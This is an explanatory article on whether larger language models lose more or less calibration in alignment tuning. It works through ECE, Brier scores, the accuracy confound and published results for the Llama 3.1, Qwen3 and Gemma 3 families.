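# Whether larger language models lose more or less calibration in alignment tuning

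## Calibration, alignment tuning and how to compare losses across model sizes

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers first pre-train the network to predict the next token over a vast body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text fluently but has not been specifically trained to answer requests. Alignment tuning adds that training and produces a tuned model, the kind people use in a chat window.

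Alignment tuning covers several techniques, which developers often combine. In instruction tuning, the model trains on requests paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank responses, and a second network called a reward model learns to predict the rankings. The language model then trains to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the language model trains on the same kind of rankings without a separate reward model.

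Alignment tuning makes language models much more useful, but it tends to damage their calibration, which is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right at that confidence. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reported this damage in models built at the AI company Anthropic, and OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 made it widely known a year later. It is less clear whether larger models, meaning those with more parameters (the adjustable values that training sets), lose more or less calibration in tuning.

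### Measuring calibration

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with a confidence of 0.8. If the model is well calibrated, about 80 of the answers are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put the general condition this way:

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

Here $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the correct one and $\hat{P}$ the model's confidence. Researchers cannot check the condition at every value of $p$ with a finite test, so they sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin.

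A reliability diagram plots each bin's confidence on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the vertical axis. Perfect calibration gives a diagonal line. The model is overconfident where the curve runs below the diagonal and underconfident where it runs above. Guo and colleagues point out that the diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a large departure from the diagonal may come from only a few questions.

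Expected calibration error (ECE) deals with this by weighting the bins. The formula comes from a 2015 paper by Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*, and Guo and colleagues write it as

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $n$ the number of answers in all, and acc and conf the accuracy and mean confidence in the bin. An invented test of 20 questions shows the arithmetic. It uses five bins of equal width, and the two lowest are empty.

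| Confidence bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 4 | 0.55 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 6 | 0.70 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 10 | 0.90 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.12. On average, then, confidence and accuracy are 12 percentage points apart.

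Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how the answers are binned as well as on the model. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives a nine-answer example in which moving from five bins to ten leaves some bins with a single answer. Kadavath and colleagues put an equal number of answers in each bin, while Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width. Comparing ECEs from different studies is therefore risky, and comparisons between model sizes are safest within a single experiment.

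A low ECE also says little about whether the confidence is any use. In Pavlovic's illustration, seven of ten pictures show a cat, and a model that answers "cat" every time with confidence 0.7 gets an ECE of exactly zero. It has told nobody which pictures to doubt. For this reason many studies report the Brier score as well, the mean squared difference between confidence $c_i$ and outcome $z_i$, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

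$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - z_i)^2$$

In the 20-question test, the Brier score is about 0.22 if we assign each answer its bin's mean confidence. A model with the same 65% accuracy that reported 0.65 confidence for every answer would have a slightly worse Brier score of about 0.23 but a much better ECE of zero. Its confidence would not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

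Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed this measure for weather forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. The original sums over all possible outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2, while the version above runs from 0 to 1. Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by hedging or bluffing. He warned in particular against forecasting only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them, which is what a language model does when it is always 100% confident.

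### Where the confidence comes from

All these formulas require a confidence for each answer, but there is no single obvious way to get one from a language model. Researchers use four main methods.

Option probability is the most direct way to measure a model's confidence. The experimenter asks a multiple-choice question with lettered answers and reads off the probability that the model gives to each letter as the next token. Kadavath and colleagues found that the model has to see the options before choosing, because otherwise its probability spreads over different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

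P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced, also works for open-ended questions. The model first proposes an answer. A second prompt contains the question, the proposed answer and two options for judging that answer, (A) true and (B) false. The probability the model assigns to "A" is its confidence in the answer.

Stated confidence is what the model writes when asked how sure it is, either as a percentage or in words. Words must be converted into numbers. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, did this with a survey in which 123 people gave probabilities for phrases such as "almost certain". Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, spaced seven phrases evenly from "very low" at 0 to "very high" at 1.

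Researchers measure sampled confidence by asking a model the same question many times, with some randomness in the output, and counting how often the answers agree in meaning. They don't need access to the model's probabilities or have to ask it how certain it is. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, use another model to reduce each response to a short answer, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same, and take the share of responses in the largest group. If seven of ten responses reduce to Paris, the confidence is 0.7. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, instead use the share of ten responses that match the first one. With ten responses, the confidence can only change in steps of 0.1.

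The four methods can give very different results for the same model. Tian and colleagues gave ChatGPT trivia questions and got an ECE of 0.140 from sampled confidence but 0.068 when the model wrote down a probability with its answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, working with the 70-billion-parameter base version of Meta's Llama 3.1, got 0.03 from P(True) and 0.27 from confidence stated in words. A comparison of a model before and after tuning therefore has to use the same method both times, or the effect of changing methods may outweigh the change in the model.

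There is a reason to expect calibration to differ before and after alignment tuning. Pre-training penalises a model for giving low probability to the text that comes next. Nakkiran and colleagues consider a base model that has a sampled confidence of 70% on a group of questions but gets only 60% of them right. Shifting some probability away from the favoured answers would lower the penalty, and pre-training should already have made such an easy improvement. They prove that calibration is equivalent to having no improvements of this kind left. The claim that pre-training makes these improvements is an assumption with partial theoretical support, and it requires the model to have some idea of how its answers will be distributed before it starts writing.

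Alignment tuning changes the objective, so the argument no longer applies. Tian and colleagues say that RLHF encourages a model to concentrate probability on the preferred answer instead of matching how often each answer is right. Kadavath and colleagues took RLHF models that looked badly miscalibrated and flattened their probabilities by adjusting a single parameter, the temperature. The same temperature, 2.5, largely repaired calibration on three different tests. This suggests that tuning had mostly exaggerated the models' confidence and left their relative preferences among answers usable. But the experiment was quick, and they warned that heavier reinforcement learning might harm calibration in ways that such an adjustment couldn't fix.

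### Two questions about size

It is easy to run together two questions about large models. One asks whether large tuned models are better calibrated than small tuned models. The other asks whether large models lost less calibration than small ones when developers tuned them. The calibration loss in the second question is a difference:

$$\text{calibration loss} = \text{ECE}_{\text{tuned}} - \text{ECE}_{\text{base}}$$

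A large model can lose more calibration in tuning than a small one and still be better calibrated afterward. Suppose tuning raises a small model's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.20 to 0.25 and a large model's from 0.03 to 0.15. The large model's ECE is still lower, but it rose by 0.12, compared with 0.05 for the small model. Anyone who tested only the tuned models would miss this larger loss.

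Answering the second question takes at least four models: a base and a tuned version at each of two sizes, preferably from one family, so that the training data and methods are similar. Few studies have all four. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, examined both size and tuning, but in separate experiments. They measured eight sizes of the Pythia family, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and found that calibration generally improved with size. They also found that instruction tuning generally made calibration worse. But the Pythia models were all base models, and the tuning experiments all started from one model, LLaMA with 7 billion parameters, so neither set of experiments tested whether larger models withstand tuning better. Yang and colleagues address only the first question, because they compared small models with large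 ones but did not compare tuned models with their bases. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did include all four, testing the base and tuned versions of a smaller and a larger model in each of three families.

### The error ceiling

Even with all four models available, accuracy complicates the comparison of calibration losses across sizes. Larger models answer more questions correctly, and each additional correct answer lowers an overconfident model's measured calibration error.

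The algebra is short. Suppose that mean confidence is higher than accuracy in every bin that contains answers. Then the absolute value signs in the ECE formula can go, since every gap has the same sign:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr) = \text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy}$$

The second step holds because weighting each bin's average by its share of the answers gives back the overall average. Yang and colleagues use the same step in a proof about overconfident models. The 20-question test bears it out: mean confidence there is 0.77 and accuracy 0.65, which leaves 0.12, the ECE from the table. Now, confidence cannot exceed 1. So

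$$\text{ECE} \le 1 - \text{accuracy}$$

and the right-hand side is the error ceiling. A model that is right 90% of the time and overconfident throughout cannot have an ECE above 0.10, however recklessly it assigns its confidence.

The ceiling on ECE can fail if some bins are underconfident. ECE ignores the direction of each bin's gap between confidence and accuracy, as *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) notes, so a single figure can mix overconfidence with underconfidence. For example, a model could be fully confident on half its answers, all of them wrong, and 50% confident on the other half, all of them right. Its accuracy would be 0.5 and its ECE 0.75, above the ceiling of 0.5. Tuned models are usually overconfident, but the bins still need checking for underconfidence.

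The ceiling also depends on which probabilities go into the calculation. It applies when ECE covers only the answer the model chose, as in the work of Kadavath and colleagues. Some studies also score the rejected options, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues say they do. With four options per question, a model that puts 100% on one option and 0% on the others would then have an ECE of (1 − accuracy)/2, because the many entries at zero dilute the average.

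A small and a large base model might each have an ECE of 0.05 and, after tuning, be 100% confident in every answer. If the small one is then right 60% of the time and the large one 80%, their ECEs are 0.40 and 0.20, so their calibration losses are 0.35 and 0.15. By that measure, tuning did less than half as much harm to the large model. But neither model's confidence helps a user tell a right answer from a wrong one, because it is the same for every answer. The losses differ only because the large model is more accurate. This is the accuracy confound, the fall in measured calibration error that comes only from an overconfident model being right more often.

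The Brier score has the same problem. For a model that is always certain, each right answer contributes 0 and each wrong answer 1, so the Brier scores are again 0.40 and 0.20. The confound also gets stronger as models improve. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) observes that where accuracy is high, a system that always reports high confidence can get a deceptively low ECE.

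None of this guarantees that larger models are better calibrated. Higher accuracy lowers ECE only if confidence does not rise as fast. Guo and colleagues trained image classifiers of increasing depth and width and found that error rates could fall while ECE grew, because the bigger networks became more overconfident on average. A lower ECE in a larger model may reflect better-placed confidence, higher accuracy, or both, and we can't tell which from ECE alone.

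### Three yardsticks for the loss

At least three measures can reasonably express how tuning changed a model's calibration. Added error is the calibration loss itself, tuned ECE minus base ECE. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report this measure, so their average increase of 15.8% means that ECE rose by 0.158, not by about a sixth. The ratio of errors is tuned ECE divided by base ECE. The highest ECE that an overconfident model can have is 1 minus its accuracy, and the share of the error ceiling is tuned ECE divided by this maximum for the tuned model.

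The table applies all three to the example above (pair A) and to a second invented pair.

| Model | Base ECE | Tuned ECE | Tuned accuracy | Added error | Ratio of errors | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A, small | 0.05 | 0.40 | 60% | 0.35 | 8 | 100% |
| Pair A, large | 0.05 | 0.20 | 80% | 0.15 | 4 | 100% |
| Pair B, small | 0.10 | 0.30 | 60% | 0.20 | 3 | 75% |
| Pair B, large | 0.02 | 0.12 | 85% | 0.10 | 6 | 80% |

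In pair A, the large model does better on both added error and the ratio, and the two models tie on share of the ceiling. In pair B, the small model has twice the added error, but the large model's error grew sixfold while the small model's grew threefold, and the large model also ended slightly nearer its ceiling. The pair B figures could therefore be truthfully reported as showing that size halves the damage, based on added error, or doubles it, based on the ratio.

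The right measure depends on the question. Added error matters to people who rely on the answers, because a model that reports 100% confidence and is right 80% of the time misleads them less often than one that is right 60% of the time, whatever the cause. But added error is a poor guide to whether tuning distorted the confidence itself. The ratio is unstable when the base model's error is small. If the large base model in pair B had measured 0.03 instead of 0.02, a difference that a new choice of bins might produce, its ratio would have dropped from 6 to 4. The share of the ceiling is also unstable at very high accuracy, where the ceiling is close to zero. It also describes the tuned model's final calibration, not the change from the base model, so a claim about loss needs the base model's share for comparison.

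Dividing by the ceiling does not completely remove the accuracy confound either. Yang and colleagues consider two models that have the same confidence pattern on right answers and the same pattern on wrong ones, but differ in how many answers they get right. If both average 0.95 confidence on right answers and 0.85 on wrong ones, and every bin is overconfident, then at 60% accuracy mean confidence is 0.91 and the ECE is 0.31, or 78% of the ceiling. At 80% accuracy, mean confidence is 0.93 and the ECE is 0.13, or 65% of the ceiling. The more accurate model still looks better, though its confidence follows the same pattern. The correction is exact only when a model is fully certain of everything it gets right, as in pair A. Yang and colleagues also develop a stricter remedy, which reweights one model's right and wrong answers until its accuracy equals the other's. In this example, reweighting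 the more accurate model raises its ECE to 0.31, equal to the other model's.

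## How calibration changes with size before alignment tuning

Any comparison of calibration losses needs a starting point, which means knowing whether large base models are better calibrated than small ones.

Early work did not clearly show that larger models are better calibrated. Dan and Roth (2021), in *On the Effects of Transformer Size on In- and Out-of-Domain Calibration*, compared pre-trained transformers of different sizes. The smaller models were calibrated as well as the larger ones, and often better, on familiar kinds of data, but the larger models tended to be better calibrated on unfamiliar kinds. The idea that larger base models are better calibrated comes more from two later studies, by Kadavath and colleagues (2022) and Zhu and colleagues (2023).

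### Four models and lettered answers

Kadavath and colleagues compared base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. They tested them on all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG Bench, a large public collection of tests for language models, and on several other question sets, including MMLU, which covers 57 subjects across the sciences and humanities. Calibration improved with size in almost all cases, and it improved further when the prompt included five solved questions before the real one.

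Accuracy also rose with size, so the accuracy confound could explain some of the improvement in calibration. Two results suggest it was not the main cause. Kadavath and colleagues saw no noticeable correlation between accuracy and ECE across the BIG Bench tasks, and their large models were well calibrated even on LogiQA, a set of logic questions that were difficult for language models of the time. These results are indirect, since a direct test would compare the sizes at equal accuracy. But the confound depends on overconfidence, and a base model whose reliability curve runs close to the diagonal is only slightly overconfident.

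The good results depended on visible, lettered options. When the experimenters replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply and calibration got much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model avoided the new option, and showing it 20 solved examples did not help. It did better on true-or-false questions about answers that people had written, though it was overconfident at the extremes. It had more trouble judging its own answers. Without solved examples, P(True), the probability it gave that an answer was true, was typically near 50% and poorly calibrated.

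On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, accuracy distorted the comparison in the opposite direction, since very low accuracy can make small models look better calibrated than they are. Brier scores for P(True) did not improve with size because the small models' programs were almost always wrong, so a small model could score well by giving every program a low probability of being right.

Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, object that Kadavath and colleagues tested only one series of models, which makes it hard to generalise to others. However, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still describes base models as reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice tasks, and tuning as harmful to calibration even when it raises accuracy.

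### Eight models trained on the same text

The Pythia models are well suited to isolating the effect of size because their developers trained all eight on the same text in the same order. Zhu and colleagues tested these models on three tasks, and size affected calibration to a different degree in each.

In next-word prediction, where the model had to supply the token at a random point in a passage, ECE was below 0.1 at every size and differed little between the smallest and largest models. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) point out in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* that a predictor can ignore the context, give each token its overall frequency in the language, and still be perfectly calibrated. So good calibration on the next token doesn't require a large model. The same researchers also recalibrated 45 public models from Pythia and other families, which reduced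 the models' prediction loss by less than 0.34% because there was very little miscalibration to remove.

In the fact generation task, the model had to produce the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage. Larger models were clearly more accurate and better calibrated. Because accuracy and calibration improved together, we can't tell from this task whether larger models placed their confidence better or were better calibrated only because they were more accurate.

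On MMLU, expected calibration error (ECE) fell with every increase in model size, although accuracy hardly changed. All eight models scored only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The drop in ECE must therefore have come from changes in confidence. Zhu and colleagues plotted each model's confidence distribution and found that it covered a narrower and lower range as the models grew.

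An example with invented numbers shows why this lowers ECE. Suppose a small model and a larger one both get 26% of the questions right and are overconfident in every bin, so that ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy. If average confidence is 0.45 for the small model and 0.31 for the larger one, their ECEs are 0.19 and 0.05. When the four option probabilities add up to 1, the favourite has at least 0.25. A model with 26% accuracy that spreads its probability almost evenly therefore has a confidence close to its accuracy, and a very low ECE.

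Zhu and colleagues suggest that the larger models were more aware of what they could not do. That may overstate the result, because a model with a confidence of roughly 0.3 in every answer gives little indication of which answers are right. The MMLU result is good evidence that overconfidence fell with size in this family, but weak evidence that the larger models were more aware of their limits.

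Calibration also changed as pre-training went on. Zhu and colleagues tracked the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and found that its calibration on MMLU mostly improved while its accuracy barely rose, although ECE went up again at the last checkpoint. In model families whose larger members were also trained for longer, the effects of size and training length would be hard to separate.

Zhu and colleagues repeated the size comparison on four other families: LLaMA, LLaMA-2, OPT and FLAN-T5. Calibration improved steadily with size in LLaMA-2, OPT and FLAN-T5, but LLaMA had outliers, which they took as a sign that other factors can disturb the trend. Google had already instruction-tuned FLAN-T5, so its results don't show how well calibrated base models are.

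### The starting point depends on the test

Later work has mostly confirmed the trend on multiple-choice questions, but the result depends on whether the prompt includes solved examples. He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, tested Llama and Llama-2 base models from 7 to 70 billion parameters on seven tasks. Large models given five solved examples were the best calibrated. Without examples, the base models were underconfident on MMLU when the expected answer was a bare letter. They often assigned most of their probability to replies that did not start with an answer letter, which left little for the options. Including examples demonstrated the expected format and largely removed the problem.

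The examples had an especially large effect on ECE in large base models, but little effect in tuned models. The choice of prompt can therefore change the apparent calibration loss, especially for large models. Suppose a large base model has an ECE of 0.03 with examples and 0.15 without, and its tuned version has 0.18 either way. The measured loss would be 0.15 with examples but only 0.03 without them, which would make tuning look almost harmless.

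*A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (2023), however, reports that adding examples to the prompt raised both accuracy and calibration error in LLaMA when there were fewer than four examples.

The advantage of size also weakens or disappears outside multiple choice. Nakkiran and colleagues found no correlation between base models' capability and the calibration of their sampled confidence. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) examines long passages of generated text and defines calibration differently. A model is calibrated in this sense if its entropy, which is its average uncertainty about its own next token as it writes, equals its prediction loss on human text. Base models became too uncertain as they went on writing, because small errors accumulated.

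Cao and colleagues fitted a power law to this error in models from 0.5 to about 70 billion parameters. The exponent was around −0.05 for encyclopedia articles and stories, which means a model ten times larger would have about 11% less error. For computer code, the exponent was around −0.3, so the same increase in size would cut the error by about half. Instruction tuning reduced entropy more in the larger Qwen2.5 models, and the largest ended up with too little, but this pattern did not hold reliably in other model families.

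### Early experiments on tuning

Although Zhu and colleagues tuned only the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, their experiments show which other factors could pass for an effect of size.

The training data affected calibration. Zhu and colleagues compared Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses that an OpenAI model had generated from 175 seed tasks, with OpenAssistant, which volunteers had written. With equal amounts of data, full fine-tuning on Alpaca harmed calibration most. After one pass through OpenAssistant, the model was better calibrated on MMLU than its base, but further passes reversed this. The researchers suspected that more varied data does less damage. They found that the OpenAssistant responses were more diverse in meaning, which is suggestive but does not isolate variety as the cause. Accuracy stayed broadly stable throughout, so changes in accuracy probably explain little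 of the difference in calibration.

LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of extra ones, damaged calibration less than full fine-tuning did. Additional passes through the data often raised ECE by only about 0.001. The difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning complicates any comparison of model sizes. If a developer used LoRA on a large model to save memory and fully fine-tuned a small one, the large model might lose less calibration for reasons unrelated to its size.

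Surprisingly, RLHF did no significant further harm to calibration. But full fine-tuning on Alpaca had already damaged the model's calibration, the reinforcement learning used LoRA, and GPT-4 had ranked the responses instead of people. He et al. got a less reassuring result with another version of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, whose confidence kept rising through both instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. In a model based on Mistral 7B, confidence stayed flat during instruction tuning and jumped during DPO.

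The temperature adjustment with which Kadavath and colleagues largely repaired their RLHF models changes each option's probability $p_i$ as follows, where $T$ is the temperature:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. For example, if a model gives one option 0.97 and three others 0.01 each, a temperature of 2.5 lowers the top option to about 0.68. It is still the top option, so accuracy does not change, and any improvement in ECE must come from the change in confidence. Such an improvement is therefore more informative than a fall in ECE between a small and a large model, which may also differ in accuracy.

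He and colleagues later tried the same temperature on the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat. Using one temperature for every task worked fairly well, but the best temperature could differ greatly between tasks. Neither experiment established whether larger models need a stronger correction than smaller ones.

### When a better start means a bigger loss

He and colleagues compared base and tuned models at several sizes, so their results do bear on the calibration lost in tuning. Averaged over the tasks, every tuned model had a higher ECE than its base. As size increased, the accuracy gap between base and tuned models shrank or reversed, but a significant calibration gap remained. The largest models in these families therefore lost calibration too, though this leaves open whether they lost more or less than the small ones.

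Plaut and colleagues concluded that greater capability does not mitigate the calibration damage from alignment tuning. They tested 14 chat models and found no significant correlation between accuracy and ECE (r = −0.21, p = 0.47). If base models become better calibrated as they improve and tuned models do not, the gap between them must widen. ECE stayed flat as accuracy rose, so confidence presumably rose too. But Plaut and colleagues tested no base models. They took the base-model trend from Kadavath and colleagues, who studied a different series, and 14 models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured both the base and tuned versions of their Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models.

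Even when researchers test a model both before and after tuning, better initial calibration affects each measure of calibration loss differently. The hypothetical models below show the worst that tuning could do to calibration if it left accuracy unchanged and made each model fully confident in every answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Base ECE | Worst tuned ECE | Most added error | Highest ratio of errors |
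|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50% | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 5 |
| Large | 80% | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 6.7 |

If tuning made both models fully confident in every answer, ECE would rise by fewer points in the large model, because the gap between the two models is much wider in their share of wrong answers than in their base ECE. But ECE would grow by a larger factor in the large model, because its base ECE is 3.3 times lower than the small model's, while its wrong answers are only 2.5 times rarer. The ratio would therefore make the large model look more damaged because its base model was so well calibrated. This happens whenever base ECE shrinks with size by a larger factor than the share of wrong answers does.

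## Three open model families, each tested at two sizes before and after tuning

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues provide the most direct measurements of calibration loss at different sizes. They tested base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 from Meta (8 and 70 billion parameters), Qwen3 from Alibaba (4 and 30 billion) and Gemma 3 from Google (4 and 27 billion). They mainly wanted to explain why tuning harms calibration, and they included two sizes to check that their findings held at both. They did not compare the losses by size, but the comparison can be calculated from their published figures.

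Testing two sizes per family can show whether the loss of calibration differs between them, but not whether it falls steadily with size, levels off or turns up again. The parameter counts also overstate the size difference between the two Qwen3 models, because the 30-billion-parameter model is a mixture of experts that uses only about 3 billion parameters per token. The developers may also have tuned the two sizes in a family differently.

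### With and without the chat template

Tuned models train on conversations in a chat template, a fixed format that uses special markers to separate the user's messages from the assistant's replies. Earlier studies tested tuned models only in this format and base models on plain text, so any difference between them could have come from the tuning or from the format.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the effect of tuning from the effect of the chat template by testing three conditions: the base model with a plain-text prompt, the tuned model with the same prompt, and the tuned model with the question inside its chat template. Each prompt contained a four-option MMLU question and ended with "Answer:", and the researchers then recorded the probability of each option. In the template condition, they placed "Answer:" at the start of the assistant's reply, so the model could not open with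 "Certainly" or "Sure". None of the prompts included solved examples. He and colleagues found that such examples have an especially large effect on the calibration of large base models.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned, no template | Accuracy, tuned, template | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, no template | ECE, tuned, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 68.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
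| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 78.6% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 69.8% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 82.1% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 57.0% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Tuning raised accuracy and worsened calibration in all six models. From the base model to the tuned model with its template, expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 0.10 in the small Llama and 0.05 in the large one, by 0.20 and 0.10 in Qwen3, and by 0.36 and 0.14 in Gemma. Measured by this increase, the larger model lost about half as much calibration as the smaller one in Llama and Qwen3, and about 40% as much in Gemma.

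The larger models also lost less calibration when measured by the ratio of ECE after tuning to ECE before. Tuning multiplied ECE by 2.5 in the small Llama and 1.9 in the large one, by 5.7 and 3.5 in Qwen3, and by 6.8 and 2.4 in Gemma. A lower starting ECE could have inflated the large models' ratios, but their base versions were little or no better calibrated than the small ones, and the large Gemma base model had a higher ECE than the small one.

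Most of the calibration loss came from the training, which added an average of 0.131 to ECE without the template. The template added another 0.027. The training also accounted for the difference between sizes. Without the template, the larger model lost less than half as much calibration as the smaller one in every family. The template's effect had no consistent relation to size, adding more error to the smaller model in Llama and Gemma and more to the larger one in Qwen3. In Llama, unlike the other families, the template accounted for about half of the total loss at both sizes.

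### Similar confidence, different accuracy

The larger tuned models were also 10 to 16 percentage points more accurate than the smaller ones, which may explain their lower ECE. One check is to divide each tuned model's ECE by its error ceiling, 1 minus accuracy. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its mean confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report neither quantity, so the figures here are calculated from their table, using the tuned models with the template.

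| Model | Error ceiling, tuned | Share of ceiling, base | Share of ceiling, tuned | Mean confidence, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.309 | 18% | 54% | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.207 | 22% | 53% | 0.90 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.270 | 13% | 89% | 0.97 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.168 | 21% | 82% | 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.419 | 12% | 101% | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.255 | 38% | 96% | 0.99 |

Most of the size advantage disappears. The two tuned Llamas are equally close to their ceilings, and the larger Qwen3 and Gemma models are only slightly further from theirs than the smaller ones.

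The larger tuned models had lower ECE because they were more accurate. As the last column shows, none was noticeably less confident than its smaller relative. Both tuned Qwen3 models had a mean confidence of about 0.97, and the larger one's ECE was lower by 0.104, almost exactly the difference in accuracy (0.102). Both Gemma models had a mean confidence close to 1. The larger Llama model was about 4 percentage points more confident than the smaller one, and had a lower ECE only because it was 10 points more accurate.

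The small Gemma model's share can reach 101% because the ceiling holds only for a model that is overconfident in every bin. A couple of right answers given with middling confidence, each alone in its bin, would be enough to push ECE this far above the ceiling.

The base column gives some evidence that larger models lose less calibration in tuning. Their share of the ceiling rose by fewer points than the smaller models' did: 30 against 36 in Llama, 60 against 76 in Qwen3 and 58 against 88 in Gemma. But this is partly because the larger base models started at a higher share. The starting shares are also unreliable, because the ceiling may not apply to a base model that is underconfident in some bins. Chance error also contributes to a low ECE, and the same amount of it makes up a larger share of a lower ceiling.

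The Brier score, like the raw ECE, rose less in the larger model of each family. It rose by 0.030 in the small Llama and 0.019 in the large one, by 0.075 and 0.029 in Qwen3, and by 0.219 and 0.103 in Gemma. Accuracy also affects the Brier score, so this result is not independent evidence that size helps.

Using a model's overall accuracy $a$ as the confidence in every answer would give a Brier score of $a(1-a)$. All six base models did better than this, but after tuning, with the template, only the two Llama models still did. The large Qwen3 model was slightly worse, at 0.143 against 0.140, and the small Gemma model was much worse, at 0.416 against 0.243. For the tuned Qwen3 and Gemma models at both sizes, overall accuracy would have been a better guide than the raw option probabilities.

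These calculations assume that ECE covers only the answer each model chose. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that they scored all four options. That would halve the maximum possible ECE, to about 0.21 for the tuned small Gemma, but the published figure is 0.421.

The published Brier score of 0.416 is too high to be an average over all four options. Under that method, a question the model got right could contribute at most 0.19, when the four probabilities are equal, and a question it got wrong could contribute at most 0.5. At 58.1% accuracy, the highest possible score would be about 0.32. The published figures do fit a calculation that uses only the chosen answer, for which a fully certain model would have both an ECE and a Brier score of 0.419. The right ceiling for these results is therefore 1 minus accuracy, and using half of it would have produced shares of up to 200%.

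### How many questions?

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues do not say how many MMLU questions they used, but the accuracies suggest 285. If so, each accuracy should be a whole number divided by 285. The published 62.81% matches 179 right answers, and 83.16% matches 237. Of the 18 accuracies, 15 fit, although only about one in 35 two-decimal percentages would fit by chance. The three exceptions all belong to tuned Gemma models and have no obvious explanation.

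The 285 questions in the experiment probably came from MMLU's development set, though another selection of five questions per subject would give the same total. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) explains that the development set has five questions for each of 57 subjects, intended as solved examples in prompts. The test set has about 14,000 questions.

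With 285 questions, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of 2.7 percentage points. The standard error of ECE can be worked out from the published figures if the model is overconfident throughout. ECE is then the average of confidence minus outcome, and the Brier score is the average of the same quantity squared, so

$$\text{standard error of ECE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\text{Brier} - \text{ECE}^2}{n}}$$

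This gives between 0.02 and 0.03 for each tuned model. A comparison of losses involves four ECEs, one for each version at each size. If their errors are independent, the difference between two losses has a standard error of about 0.04. It would be smaller if the models tended to fail on the same questions.

By that standard, the 0.05 difference between the two Llama losses could easily be chance. The 0.10 difference in Qwen3 is about two and a half standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. The 0.22 difference in Gemma is far too large to be sampling error.

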